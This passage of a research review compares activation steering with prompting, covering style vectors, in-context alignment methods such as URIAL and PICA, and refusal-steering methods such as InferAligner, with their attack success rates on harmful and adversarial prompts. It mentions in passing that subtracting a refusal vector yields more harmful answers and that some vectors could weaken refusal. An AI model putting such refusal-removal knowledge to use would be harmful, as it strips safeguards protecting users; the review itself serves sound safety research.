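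Topic leakage is a particular problem when the target is one person's style, because people write about their own subjects. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with scientific abstracts in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*. They took three abstracts by an author and had the model write a neutral abstract for each paper. The vector is the average difference between the author's version and the neutral one, so the topic should cancel out.

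They measured style with a classifier that attributes abstracts to one of 203 authors. It identified the author of 53.2% of the real abstracts, but it also matched 31.0% of the model's neutral abstracts to the right author, evidently from their topics. On validation data, the same-topic vector reached 36.0%. The method of Konen and colleagues, which contrasts an author with other authors, reached 34.0%, or about four fewer abstracts. The measure may understate the benefit of the same-topic vector, since a vector that also adds an author's favourite subjects could score well for that reason.

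The same-topic contrast also has a confound. Each pair contrasts human writing with machine writing, so the vector includes whatever distinguishes the two in general. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their gains are specific to each author.

On the test set, the vector reached 34.5%. Putting the three example abstracts in the prompt gave only 28.1%, less than with no examples, and the order was the same for 328 new authors. Training extra weights reached 49.8% but made the text worse. A language model chose the unstyled abstracts over the real ones 98% of the time, but chose those from the trained weights only 38% of the time. These results come from one small model, Qwen3 4B, and from a draft whose method description still has unfilled placeholders.

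The number of layers mattered more than the choice of contrast. At a strength of 1, the vector worked at layers 18 to 20, but adding it at all 36 layers reduced accuracy to 2.5%. Diallo and colleagues steered every layer successfully, but with strengths of at most 0.35.

### Extracting style without parallel texts

Parallel texts, which have the same content in different styles, would prevent most leakage. They are expensive to collect, and for many styles there are none. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, replace them with two versions of the same model:

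1. Train a small set of extra weights so that the model represents texts in one style as similar to each other and different from texts in the opposite style.
2. Run each text through the model with and without the extra weights, and subtract the activations. Both runs receive the same input, so its content should cancel.
3. Keep the eight main directions of variation among these differences and discard the rest as noise.
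4. Combine the differences with a geometric median, which unusual texts affect less than they affect a mean.

Step 2 uses activations averaged over the words that the model generates, so some difference in content could remain if the two versions produce different answers. The method also needs training, unlike an ordinary mean difference.

The main test was to make answers to everyday questions more or less technically difficult. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rated the difficulty from 1 to 10. On Qwen2.5 7B, Wang and colleagues' vector gave 8.42 when steering towards complex answers and 2.77 when steering towards simple ones. Removing the contrastive part of the training changed these scores only slightly, to 8.24 and 3.01. An ordinary mean difference did nearly as well, at 8.00 and 2.85, as long as it used the average over all tokens. When Wang and colleagues built their own vector from the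 last token only, the scores were 4.26 and 4.73, so it no longer controlled difficulty at all. In-context vectors also use only the last token and may have the same weakness, although their pairs are better matched.

Simplifying the answers made them less accurate. On Llama 3.1 8B, they scored only 4.06 out of 10 for scientific accuracy. A method that blends the weights of two trained models scored 7.26, but its answers were somewhat less simple.

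Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, create each pair by prompting the model to paraphrase a sample of an author's writing with one aspect reversed, for example with literal language in place of figurative language. Subtracting the paraphrase from the sample gives a vector for that aspect. Their main method merges the vectors for figurative language, tone, perspective and structure.

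They tested it on actual style transfer, in which the model has to rewrite one person's text in another's style. These are the results on Reddit posts with Qwen3 4B:

| Method | Style score | Similarity in meaning | Wording shared with the sample | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt with the sample | 0.737 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.3 |
| Prompt with an analysis of the style | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.074 | 25.6 |
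| Vector from contrast with other styles | 0.512 | 0.729 | 0.057 | 2.2 |
| Single vector from contrast with neutral text | 0.655 | 0.770 | 0.045 | 1.6 |
| Merged vectors for four aspects | 0.678 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.3 |

The simple prompt had the highest style score largely because the model copied the sample. Among the methods that didn't copy, the merged vectors came closest to the target style and preserved the most meaning. The method of Konen and colleagues, in the third row, did slightly worse than the more careful prompt on both measures. On longer texts, the careful prompt preserved meaning better than the merged vectors (0.926 against 0.863) but matched the style less well (0.612 against 0.715).

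Tran and colleagues also had people compare the merged vectors with TinyStyler, a small model trained for style transfer. The judges preferred the vectors in 114 of 185 decisions, not counting ties. The researchers did not have people compare the vectors with prompting.

When every text was given the same strength, increasing it raised the style score to a peak at about 0.5, and similarity in meaning dropped sharply beyond that point. Tran and colleagues therefore search for a separate strength for each text, which requires generating the text several times.

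### The evidence for each style

The evidence that vectors can change style is strongest for emotion, because people judged the results, though the vectors worked for only five of the six emotions. Two groups have shown that vectors can change sentiment, including Brumley and colleagues, who made reviews more positive with in-context vectors they rebuilt.

Vectors also change formality well, at least on automatic measures. GPT-4.1 rated Wang and colleagues' outputs 8.61 out of 10 for formality after steering towards formal text and 2.22 after steering towards informal text. A mean-difference vector scored 6.83 and 2.30, and its formal text was much less fluent. Wang and colleagues didn't compare either vector with an instruction to write formally. Tran and colleagues found that their vectors beat prompts on formality, but the vectors' advantage over TinyStyler was smaller for formality than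 for whole authorial styles.

Steering towards a literary style has not been well tested. Konen and colleagues show that a classifier can recognise Shakespearean text from the model's activations, but they support the steering only with examples. In one, a definition of happiness becomes suitably antiquated but also gains a reference to a soul that "duly commends itself to the Lord". The modern version doesn't mention religion, so this may be another case of leakage. The evidence for the styles of individual authors is better but mixed, with small gains on scientific abstracts and larger ones on social media posts.

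### Combining styles

The results of adding style vectors together are hard to predict. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that earlier studies found destructive interference in some cases and mild success in others. It claims that addition works reliably if each vector has its own layer and strength. However, its tests combine output language, conciseness and the removal of refusals, and only conciseness is a style in the usual sense.

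Vectors interfere with each other partly because each one acts on hidden states that the others have already changed. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) uses small trained gates to control the steering for each attribute, and proposes retraining them with all the interventions active so that each gate adapts to the effects of the others. *ORBIT* (2026) works without training. It rotates the hidden state within a space that covers all the attributes, which leaves the state's length unchanged.

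Some styles are also hard to separate because they go together in ordinary writing. Wang and colleagues added vectors for formality and technical difficulty at varying strengths. The formality and difficulty scores changed smoothly, but strengthening either vector tended to raise both. A user who wants a difficult subject explained in casual language would therefore have to adjust one vector to offset the other.

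Tran and colleagues found that the vectors for different aspects of an author's style all pointed partly in the same direction. After they removed this shared direction, 60% of the pairs pointed in partly opposite directions, so averaging the vectors cancels some of what is specific to each aspect. On development data, the average of four aspects had a style score of 0.442, compared with 0.463 for figurative language alone, the best single aspect. A merge that keeps only entries with the majority sign, similar to the one Yi and colleagues used for detoxification, scored 0.428. The best merge gives more weight to entries that are large compared with those of the other vectors, and to vectors that agree with the rest. It scored 0.485, only 0.022 more than figurative language alone.

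## Can a vector replace safety demonstrations in the prompt?

Behaving like an assistant is partly a matter of style, and a vector can supply some of that style. But in the most direct test, on three models without assistant training, a vector alone recovered only 73%, 16% and 61% of the safety gain from demonstrations in the prompt. A hybrid method did better than demonstrations alone, but it keeps them in the prompt until the model has written the first ten tokens of each answer.

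### Safety from a prompt alone

A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant, called a tuned model, by training it further on example answers and human preferences. Lin and colleagues get much of the same behaviour from a prompt, using a method they call URIAL.

The prompt starts with general rules, adapted from the system prompt of Llama 2 Chat, that tell the model to be helpful, polite, honest and harmless. Three demonstrations follow, with questions about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the torture question is a refusal, but it also includes comfort and constructive suggestions for the user.

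Lin and colleagues arrived at this method by comparing base models with their tuned versions. They had tuned models answer 1,000 questions and checked how the base model ranked the tuned model's choice at every token. On average, the base model ranked that choice first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Most of the larger differences were in words that set the tone, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and they were more common near the start of an answer. A base model therefore seems to need help mainly with the style and opening of its answers, and a few demonstrations can provide that help.

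They tested URIAL on just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 instructions that includes 200 attempts to get harmful answers. ChatGPT rated the answers to these 200 for safety, from 1 to 5:

| Prompt | Prompt length in tokens | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no demonstrations | – | 1.57 | – | 1.50 |
| URIAL, one demonstration | 543 | – | – | 4.88 |
| URIAL, three demonstrations | 1,011 | 4.29 | 4.92 | 4.96 |
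| URIAL, eight demonstrations | 2,026 | 4.97 | 5.00 | – |
| Tuned model | – | 5.00 | 4.75 | 5.00 |

With ordinary demonstrations, which lacked the general rules and the carefully styled answers, Llama 2 7B scored only 1.97. Going from three demonstrations to eight made the model safer but lowered its other five scores, including helpfulness (from 4.22 to 4.08).

Llama 2 70B was given only one demonstration, the one about renewable energy. Its safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.88 even though the prompt contained no harmful request and no refusal. The improvement must have come from the general rules or from the manner of the one answer. So "safety demonstrations" may be a misleading name for what makes the prompt work, at least for a large model.

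### Which demonstrations make a model safer

Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, measured the effect of individual demonstrations on a base model. They had a language model score the answer to each test question with and without the demonstration in the prompt, and averaged the differences. If *s*(*q*) is the score for question *q* without the demonstration and *s*(*q*, *c*) the score with demonstration *c*, the effect over a set of questions *Q* is

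$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\big(s(q,c)-s(q)\big).$$

They calculated this separately for safety and for five other qualities, such as helpfulness and depth. They then took the 20 most effective demonstrations from a collection of ordinary dialogues and the 20 most effective from a collection of requests that a model should refuse. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote the answers in several styles. The average effects on safety were:

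| Style of the answer | Ordinary dialogues | Requests to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 1.93 |
| Introduction, steps and summary | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Longer | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Human-like tone | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| All three of these changes | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Refusal followed by advice | – | 2.19 |

Only demonstrations of refusals had a large effect. Rewriting a refusal as a long, friendly and well-structured answer removed most of its benefit, presumably because little of the refusal remained. This is direct evidence that a pleasant tone and a willingness to refuse are separate properties. The same should hold for safety vectors built from examples, so it makes sense to include refusals among those examples.

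However, the refusals with advice raised helpfulness by only 0.51 points, compared with 1.69 for the ordinary dialogues with all three changes. Hua and colleagues therefore tried sets of two ordinary demonstrations and one refusal. Their best results modestly beat the strongest existing method, averaging 4.56 against 4.34 on just-eval-instruct and 4.60 against 4.50 on Alpaca-Eval, another set of instructions. They also used just-eval-instruct to measure the effects of individual demonstrations, so part of the gain there may come from choosing demonstrations that suit that test.

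### Where in the text the demonstrations matter

To find out which tokens the demonstrations affect, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, ran 100 dialogues through Llama 2 7B with and without demonstrations in front. (This is not the group that proposed in-context vectors.) At every position, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token under the two prompts. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

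$$D = \sum_{x} p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities of token *x* under the two prompts. It is zero when the prompts lead to identical probabilities. As a control, they also compared two prompts with different demonstrations.

The demonstrations changed the probabilities most at the start of the user's query, at the separator tokens that mark its end, and at the start of the answer. The probabilities at the start of the query also differed between the two sets of demonstrations, so the change there seems to be a reaction to whatever text came before. At the separators and the first tokens of the answer, the two sets had similar effects. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that the model stores what it learned from the demonstrations in the hidden states of the separators, and that this matters mostly for the opening of the answer, after which the demonstrations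 become redundant.

The fading effect agrees with what Lin and colleagues found when they compared base and tuned models. But the same dialogue followed both prompts, so at later positions the model already had part of an answer to work from. The measurement supports the claim that a base model can continue an answer that has started well. It is weaker evidence that the model will keep answering well when it writes the whole answer itself.

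### PICA

Liu, Li and colleagues turned this finding into a method called progressive in-context alignment, or PICA. For each query, it works as follows:

1. The model receives the demonstrations, the query and the separators, and writes the first ten tokens of the answer.
2. During this stage, the method stores the separators' hidden states from the first *L* layers.
3. It removes the demonstrations, which leaves the query, the separators and the ten tokens.
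4. When the model processes this shorter text, the method replaces the separators' hidden states in the first *L* layers with the stored ones. The remaining layers work as usual.
5. The model completes the answer without the demonstrations.

For a separator token, if $h_l$ is its hidden state at layer *l* and $h_l^{\text{demo}}$ the stored one, step 4 is

$$h_l = \begin{cases} h_l^{\text{demo}} & \text{if } l \le L,\\[2pt] \mathrm{Layer}_l(h_{l-1}) & \text{if } l > L. \end{cases}$$

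The stored states are a form of task vector, but they cover several tokens and many layers. The method replaces states rather than adding to them, so it has no steering strength to set.

A more important difference from in-context vectors is that the separators come after the query, so their hidden states depend on the query as well as the demonstrations. A developer can compute an in-context vector once and then discard the examples, but PICA has to recompute the hidden states for each new query and also needs the demonstrations for the first ten tokens.

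Liu, Li and colleagues chose a ten-token opening as a compromise between quality and speed. On general instructions, PICA began to outperform ordinary demonstrations when the opening was about eight tokens long, and extending it beyond ten brought little improvement. Performance rose with the number of layers at first, then levelled off or dropped slightly.

### How much safety the vector carries

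The safety test again used just-eval-instruct, this time with GPT-4 as the judge. Liu, Li and colleagues tested the full method and each half of it separately. In one variant, the model had the stored states but wrote the whole answer without demonstrations. In the other, it had demonstrations for the first ten tokens but no stored states afterwards.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
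|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.61 |
| Demonstrations throughout | 1.98 | 4.09 | 3.03 |
| Vector alone | 1.73 | 2.22 | 2.48 |
| Demonstrations for ten tokens, no vector | 1.78 | 4.01 | 4.17 |
| PICA | 2.09 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| Tuned model | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The vector recovers about 73% of the demonstrations' benefit for Llama 2 7B, 16% for Llama 2 13B and 61% for Mistral 7B. Each percentage is the vector's gain over the bare model divided by the demonstrations' gain. For Llama 2 7B, this is (1.73 − 1.05) / (1.98 − 1.05).

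The vector recovered 73% of the improvement from demonstrations on Llama 2 7B, but that improvement was small, and a score of 1.98 out of 5 is still unsafe. On Llama 2 13B, the demonstrations made a real difference, but the vector recovered less than half of it.

In two of the three models, the vector replaced the demonstrations much better for helpfulness than for safety. On Llama 2 13B, the helpfulness score was 3.26 without demonstrations, 4.38 with them and 4.24 with the vector alone, so the vector recovered 88% of the gain. It recovered all of the helpfulness gain on Mistral 7B and 73% on Llama 2 7B, the same share as for safety. The stored states in the first two models therefore carried the instruction to answer like an assistant better than the instruction to refuse. A developer who tested such a vector only on ordinary questions could easily overestimate how safe it makes the model.

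Most of PICA's safety comes from the first ten tokens. Llama 2 13B scored 4.01 with demonstrations for only those tokens and no vector, almost as high as with demonstrations throughout. This makes sense especially for refusals, because ten tokens are enough for an apology and the start of a refusal, and a model trained to continue text will probably carry on in the same way. Adding the vector raised the scores by 0.17 to 0.36 points.

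Oddly, removing the demonstrations made Mistral 7B safer by more than a point. The demonstrations may not have encouraged refusals especially well. The default prompt that Liu, Li and colleagues print asks for thorough, well-structured answers and includes nothing about harmful requests, and its example is a list of poems about the moon. If the demonstrations for the safety test were similar, they may have made the model more likely to comply in the rest of its answer. Liu, Li and colleagues also compared five sets of demonstrations and found that PICA's results varied less between sets than those of ordinary demonstrations. They attribute this to poor demonstrations having less time to affect the answer.

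On the much larger Llama 2 70B, the vector alone also fell short, scoring 3.71 for safety compared with 4.71 for demonstrations throughout and 4.70 for PICA. The recovered share can't be calculated for this model because the published row for the base model without demonstrations is an exact copy of the Llama 2 7B row, apparently by mistake.

The tuned version of Mistral 7B is a poor baseline for PICA. It scored only 2.00, against PICA's 4.34, but Lin and colleagues gave the same tuned model 4.75 on a test of the same name. They also measured 4.29 for Llama 2 7B with three demonstrations, while Liu, Li and colleagues report 1.98. Different demonstrations could explain the Llama gap but not the Mistral gap, since the tuned model had no demonstrations in either test. The change of judge, or different system prompts, must account for much of the Mistral gap. Scores therefore can't be compared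 between the two papers, though comparisons within each paper should still hold. If even part of the Llama gap comes from the wording of the demonstrations, better demonstrations would improve safety far more than PICA did.

PICA also often gave poor answers to requests for lists, such as naming some famous world music artists. Liu, Li and colleagues found that the divergence in such answers rose again at the start of each item. List items are fairly independent, so the model needs guidance at the start of each one, but the ten tokens generated with demonstrations cover only the start of the first. This could also affect safety, because step-by-step instructions may become harmful only at a later step, after the demonstrations have been removed.

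### What the demonstrations cost

With PICA, Llama 2 7B generated answers 5.45 times as fast as it did with demonstrations in the prompt throughout. Without demonstrations or PICA, it was 5.81 times as fast, so PICA achieved nearly all of the possible speed-up. PICA made Llama 2 13B 4.83 times as fast and Mistral 7B 4.93 times as fast.

These figures come from conditions few users would encounter. Liu, Li and colleagues forced every answer to be 4,096 tokens long and used no extra techniques to speed up generation. By comparison, URIAL's answers on Llama 2 7B averaged 200 words.

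A rough calculation suggests that the speedup depends heavily on the software. If a query has 50 tokens and the answer has 4,096, the context averages about 2,100 tokens during generation, or 3,100 with URIAL's 1,011-token prompt. If the time per token were proportional to context length, removing the prompt would make the model about 1.5 times as fast. A speedup of 5.45 times suggests much longer demonstrations or software that repeats a lot of work.

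Lin and colleagues recommend prompt caching, which stores the model's computations for the opening of a prompt and reuses them. When a model processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, the keys and values, which the model uses to draw information from that token when it processes later ones. The software stores these lists. Since URIAL's demonstrations are the same for every query, caching avoids most of the repeated computation and considerably weakens the case for using vectors to save computation.

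A cached prompt still takes up memory. For Llama 2 7B, the keys and values of one token take up about half a megabyte at two bytes per number, so the 1,011 tokens of URIAL's prompt need about 530 megabytes. An in-context vector for the same model needs a quarter of a megabyte. But the stored prompt adds only about 4% to the roughly 13 gigabytes that the model's weights take up, and many requests can share one copy. The model also has to read the stored keys and values for every token it writes, which slows it down somewhat.

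Demonstrations also take up space in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. URIAL's three demonstrations and rules fill a quarter of Llama 2's 4,096-token window, and the version with eight demonstrations fills half. A thousand tokens hardly matter for newer models with much longer windows.

Caching the demonstrations helps PICA less than it helps the alternative of keeping them in the prompt. Once they are cached, PICA no longer saves the work of processing them, only the work of attending to them after the tenth token. It also has to process the query a second time without them. If a user attaches a long document to a short question, the second pass could make PICA slower than keeping the demonstrations in the prompt.

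Lin and colleagues also tested retrieving new demonstrations for each query, choosing the most similar examples from a collection of 800,000. Caching doesn't help when the demonstrations change with every query, so a vector would save the most computation in this setting. However, the retrieved demonstrations did little for safety. With them, Llama 2 7B scored 2.17 for safety, barely more than with ordinary fixed demonstrations and far less than URIAL's 4.29.

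### Prompting against steering in general

A tuned model can also follow a plain instruction, without demonstrations or a vector. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions with many kinds of steering on the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The model had to answer ordinary requests while including an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The comparison used 500 concepts for each layer tested.

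For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction about the concept, which went in front of the request. For most of the steering methods, Wu and colleagues used 144 example texts per concept, half of which contained it. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for how well it responded to the request, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings,

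$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

which punishes one-sided results. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and any answer with a rating of 0 scores 0. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. The average scores over the two layers of each model were:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
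| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The mean-difference vector is the closest of these to an ordinary example-derived vector, and its average score was less than a third of prompting's. The larger model followed instructions much better than the smaller one, but was no easier to steer with this vector. This suggests that prompting's advantage may grow as models improve, although two models from one family can't establish a trend. ReFT-r1 did much better than the mean difference because Wu and colleagues trained its vector to make the model produce the example answers. The examples were therefore adequate, and much of the mean-difference vector's weakness came from how it was computed from them.

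The mean difference worked better for detecting a concept than for making a model produce it. It was among the best methods when Wu and colleagues used the vectors to detect whether a text contained the concept. A direction can therefore separate two groups of texts reliably and still be poor for steering.

*AxBench* probably understates what a vector from well-matched pairs can do. It used the same negative examples for every concept, and these were answers to other requests, so the subtraction left in many differences unrelated to the concept. It also applied each vector at only one layer. It tested concepts rather than refusals, and compared vectors with instructions rather than demonstrations. Instructions also have an advantage on tuned models, which developers train to follow them. On models without such training, Eshraghi and colleagues found that steering selected tokens usually reduced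 toxicity more than a safety instruction did.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* was unfair to sparse autoencoders, the networks that translate hidden states into a large set of features. They suspected that many features had the wrong labels. To find better labels, they took posts from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer websites and matched each feature to the topic tags of the posts that activated it. They also kept only features that seemed likely to affect the output.

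With these features, steering Gemma 2 9B scored close to the LoRA result from *AxBench* but below prompting. Part of the improvement may come from easier concepts, because prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones. Steering nearly matched prompting on the rating for whether the concept was present, so the remaining gap must lie in fluency and in responding to the request. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" to the model and therefore consider it less useful in production.

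## Can example-derived vectors make a model refuse harmful requests?

Example-derived vectors can make a model refuse harmful requests, at least when the harm is obvious. In the strongest result, steering cut the average attack success rate on three fine-tuned models from about 36% to zero. However, that method needs a second model that already refuses harmful requests, and the tests didn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

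A polite answer can still be harmful, so a refusal vector has to change whether the model answers, not just how it phrases the answer. To build one, researchers usually compare harmful requests with harmless ones, such as a question about picking a neighbour's lock and one about oiling your own, rather than toxic sentences with their rewrites, as in detoxification. They read the hidden state at the end of each request, before the model writes anything.

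To make a model refuse, researchers may add the average hidden state after harmful requests minus the average after harmless ones, a difference called the refusal direction. The sign can be confusing, because to make text polite they add the polite state minus the toxic one. Adding the refusal direction works if the states come from a model with safety training, because its hidden state after a harmful request includes whatever leads it to refuse. A model without safety training answers both kinds of request, so the difference may encode that a request is harmful without encoding any tendency to refuse.

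Hazra and colleagues avoided this problem by contrasting harmful answers with safe ones, though their in-context vector had only a modest effect by itself.

### InferAligner

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InferAligner*, take the vector from one model and add it to another. (This is not the group behind *Causal-Steer*.) The model they want to make safer is the target model. The other is a safety-trained model built on the same base model, such as Llama 2 7B Chat for a target built on Llama 2 7B. The method has four steps:

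1. Run 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests through the safety-trained model. At each layer, subtract the average hidden state of the last token in the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the steering vector $\theta_l$ for layer *l*.
2. Do the same with the target model. This gives a second vector, $s_l$, which serves only to detect harmful requests.
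3. When a new request arrives, measure how far its last hidden state $h_l$ extends along $s_l$, and compare this with a threshold.
4. If the value is above the threshold, add the steering vector at every token in the middle layers. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$h_{l,t} \leftarrow h_{l,t} + \alpha\, g\, \theta_l, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_l^{\top} h_l + b_l > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

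The number *g* is the gate. The constant $b_l$ is minus the average projection of all the example requests. If the average projection onto $s_l$ is 3 for harmful examples and 1 for harmless ones, the threshold is 2, so a request at 2.5 triggers steering and one at 1.5 doesn't. Raising $b_l$ lowers the threshold, so the gate triggers steering on more harmful requests and probably more harmless ones too.

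Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B into three specialist models, for finance, medicine and mathematics. They compared their method with two safety prompts and two training baselines. Self-Reminder puts instructions against harmful content before and after the user's request. Goal Priority adds an instruction to put harmlessness before helpfulness. Safety fine-tuning adds 100 examples of safe answers to the specialist training data. The other training baseline applies the specialist training to Llama 2 7B Chat instead of the base model.

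The harmful requests came from AdvBench. A further 500 were adversarial prompts, meant to get past a model's safety training. The attack success rates below are averages over the three specialist models:

| Method | Attack success, direct requests | Attack success, adversarial prompts | Accuracy, finance | Accuracy, medicine | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 37.3% | 92.9% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
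| Self-Reminder | 23.0% | 32.6% | 92.8% | 43.4% | 38.0% |
| Goal Priority | 13.3% | 14.5% | 92.4% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 0.3% | 9.3% | 92.9% | 40.1% | 36.7% |
| Specialist training of the chat model | 0.5% | 1.7% | 93.7% | 40.6% | 36.8% |
| InferAligner | 0.0% | 0.1% | 92.9% | 42.7% | 39.0% |

InferAligner had the lowest attack success rates and left accuracy unchanged. Across all three models, it allowed only one harmful answer to the adversarial prompts. The grading looks reliable because GPT-3.5 Turbo, which judged the answers, agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample. The other grading methods, including a search for stock refusal phrases, reached at most 78%.

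The advantage over training is smaller than the table suggests. The chat model with specialist training was almost as safe, and its accuracy was about two points lower in medicine and mathematics but almost one point higher in finance. InferAligner needs a safety-trained relative of the target model, so a developer starting from scratch could fine-tune that relative instead. The method is more useful for a model that already exists. For example, the vector from the Llama 2 chat model was applied to LLaVA, an image-and-text model whose language component derives from Llama 2. LLaVA then refused all 100 harmful requests in a test that combined pictures with text.

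It's also unclear how much the vector contributes. Wang and colleagues describe a simpler version, for models with no safety-trained relative, that returns a fixed refusal when the gate detects a harmful request. They expect this to have a similar effect, though the response wouldn't explain why the model refuses. If so, the attack success rates mainly measure how well the gate separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the vector mainly improves the wording of the refusal.

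The examples make that separation fairly easy. The harmful ones are AdvBench instructions, and the harmless ones are questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so a gate could partly tell them apart by whether they are commands or questions. The unchanged accuracy shows that the gate caused no measurable harm on specialist tasks, but Wang and colleagues note that these tasks are clearly harmless. A question about how to kill a Python process would be a harder test, and without such questions the false refusal rate is unknown.

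### Why the source of the vector matters

Wang and colleagues also tried steering each target model with its own vector. Adding it didn't reliably reduce the attack success rate. Subtracting it did, but the answers became vague and sometimes had nothing to do with the request. These answers often scored between 2.5 and 3.5 on a scale from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe). The vector from the chat model produced clear refusals when added and more harmful answers when subtracted.

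The target model's own vector was still good enough for the gate. The fine-tuned base models therefore represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but this didn't make them refuse the harmful ones. *AxBench* found the same gap between detection and steering for mean-difference vectors.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, had the same problem with the base version of Llama 2 13B. Contrasting harmful and harmless requests didn't steer it towards refusal because it answered both. They report that they contrasted safe and unsafe answers to harmful requests instead, although an appendix describes reversing the vector from the requests. For a base model with no related safety-trained model, pairs of answers look like the better choice.

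### One vector for each kind of harm

In *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) compute a separate vector for each category of harm instead of using one vector for all harmful requests. They want the vectors to lead the model to a harmless answer on the same topic rather than a refusal.

Their main data come from three of the 11 categories in CatQA, a set of harmful questions with 50 per category. GPT-4 wrote a harmless question on the same topic for each harmful one. The vector for a category is the average attention output for the harmless questions minus the average for the harmful ones. They add it at every token in a single layer.

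They tried three variations. The first replaces the matched harmless questions with unrelated everyday instructions. In the second, the model answers each question, GPT-4 labels the answer as safe or unsafe, and the vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. The third keeps only the longer half of the differences between pairs, on the theory that a short difference contains little information about harm.

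These are the shares of unsafe answers from the model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues call Llama2-7B Instruct:

| Category | Unsteered | Matched questions | Everyday instructions | Sorted by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 80% | 65% | 0% | 50% |
| Physical harm | 80% | 55% | 0% | 40% |

On Llama 3 8B, all three methods in the table reduced the share of unsafe answers from between 80% and 92.5% to zero. But with matched questions, text quality fell sharply. For physical harm, an automatic grader's coherence score fell from 2.93 to 1.95, and its helpfulness score from 1.07 to 0.50. Everyday instructions reduced quality less, with coherence falling from 2.98 to 2.52 in the same category and rising in another. Keeping only the longer differences made the answers safer, often without further loss of quality.

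The sign of these vectors may explain the damage. They are computed as harmless minus harmful, the reverse of the InferAligner vector, so adding them resembles subtracting the target model's own vector, which made answers safer but vague. The unsteered models were also much less safe than Meta's chat models usually are, so they probably had little safety training. If a model has no strong tendency to refuse, moving its state towards harmless requests may mainly make it answer a different question. In a model with safety training, the same vector could weaken refusal.

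The numbers are also less exact than they look. All the CatQA percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests around 40 questions per category, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues report the best drop they found. Even without steering, Llama 3 8B scored 0.54 for helpfulness on adult content in one comparison and 0.87 in another, so differences of a few tenths in text quality mean little.

A larger test used BeaverTails, a collection of labelled conversations, with 150 to 200 prompts in each of three categories. Sorting by answer cut the rate of unsafe answers from Llama 3 8B from 61–85% without steering to 3–7%. Coherence hardly changed and helpfulness rose, which makes this the best evidence for the method.

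None of these experiments shows that using a separate vector for each category helps, because none compared this with using a single vector for all of them. Everyday instructions also worked, which suggests that close matching isn't necessary, although the harmful half of each contrast still came from one category. A user would also need to identify the category of a new request before choosing a vector. However, Joad and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for separate vectors. They found that different kinds of non-compliance involve distinct directions, and other researchers cite their work as evidence that single vectors are limited.

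### How much helpfulness does safety cost?

A stronger vector should make refusal more likely, but it also disturbs everything else the model does. Wolf and colleagues try to derive how quickly each effect grows. Their argument depends on three assumptions about the final hidden state, from which the model computes the next token:

- The total change in this state is proportional to the steering strength. A strength of $\alpha$ moves it by a distance of $\lambda\alpha$.
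- When the request is relevant to the vector, the change favours every token that begins a safe answer over every token that begins an unsafe one, by at least a margin $\Delta$ for each unit of distance.
- When the request is unrelated, the change raises and lowers the scores of the likely answers at random.

The alignment score *B* is the probability of a safe answer minus the probability of an unsafe one. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a model that refuses 10% of harmful requests has a *B* of −0.8.

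A model's probabilities depend exponentially on its token scores. Under the second assumption, steering therefore multiplies the odds of a safe answer by at least $e^{\Delta\lambda\alpha}$. Converting the odds back into *B* gives

$$B(\alpha) \ge \tanh\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\lambda\,\alpha + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\Big),$$

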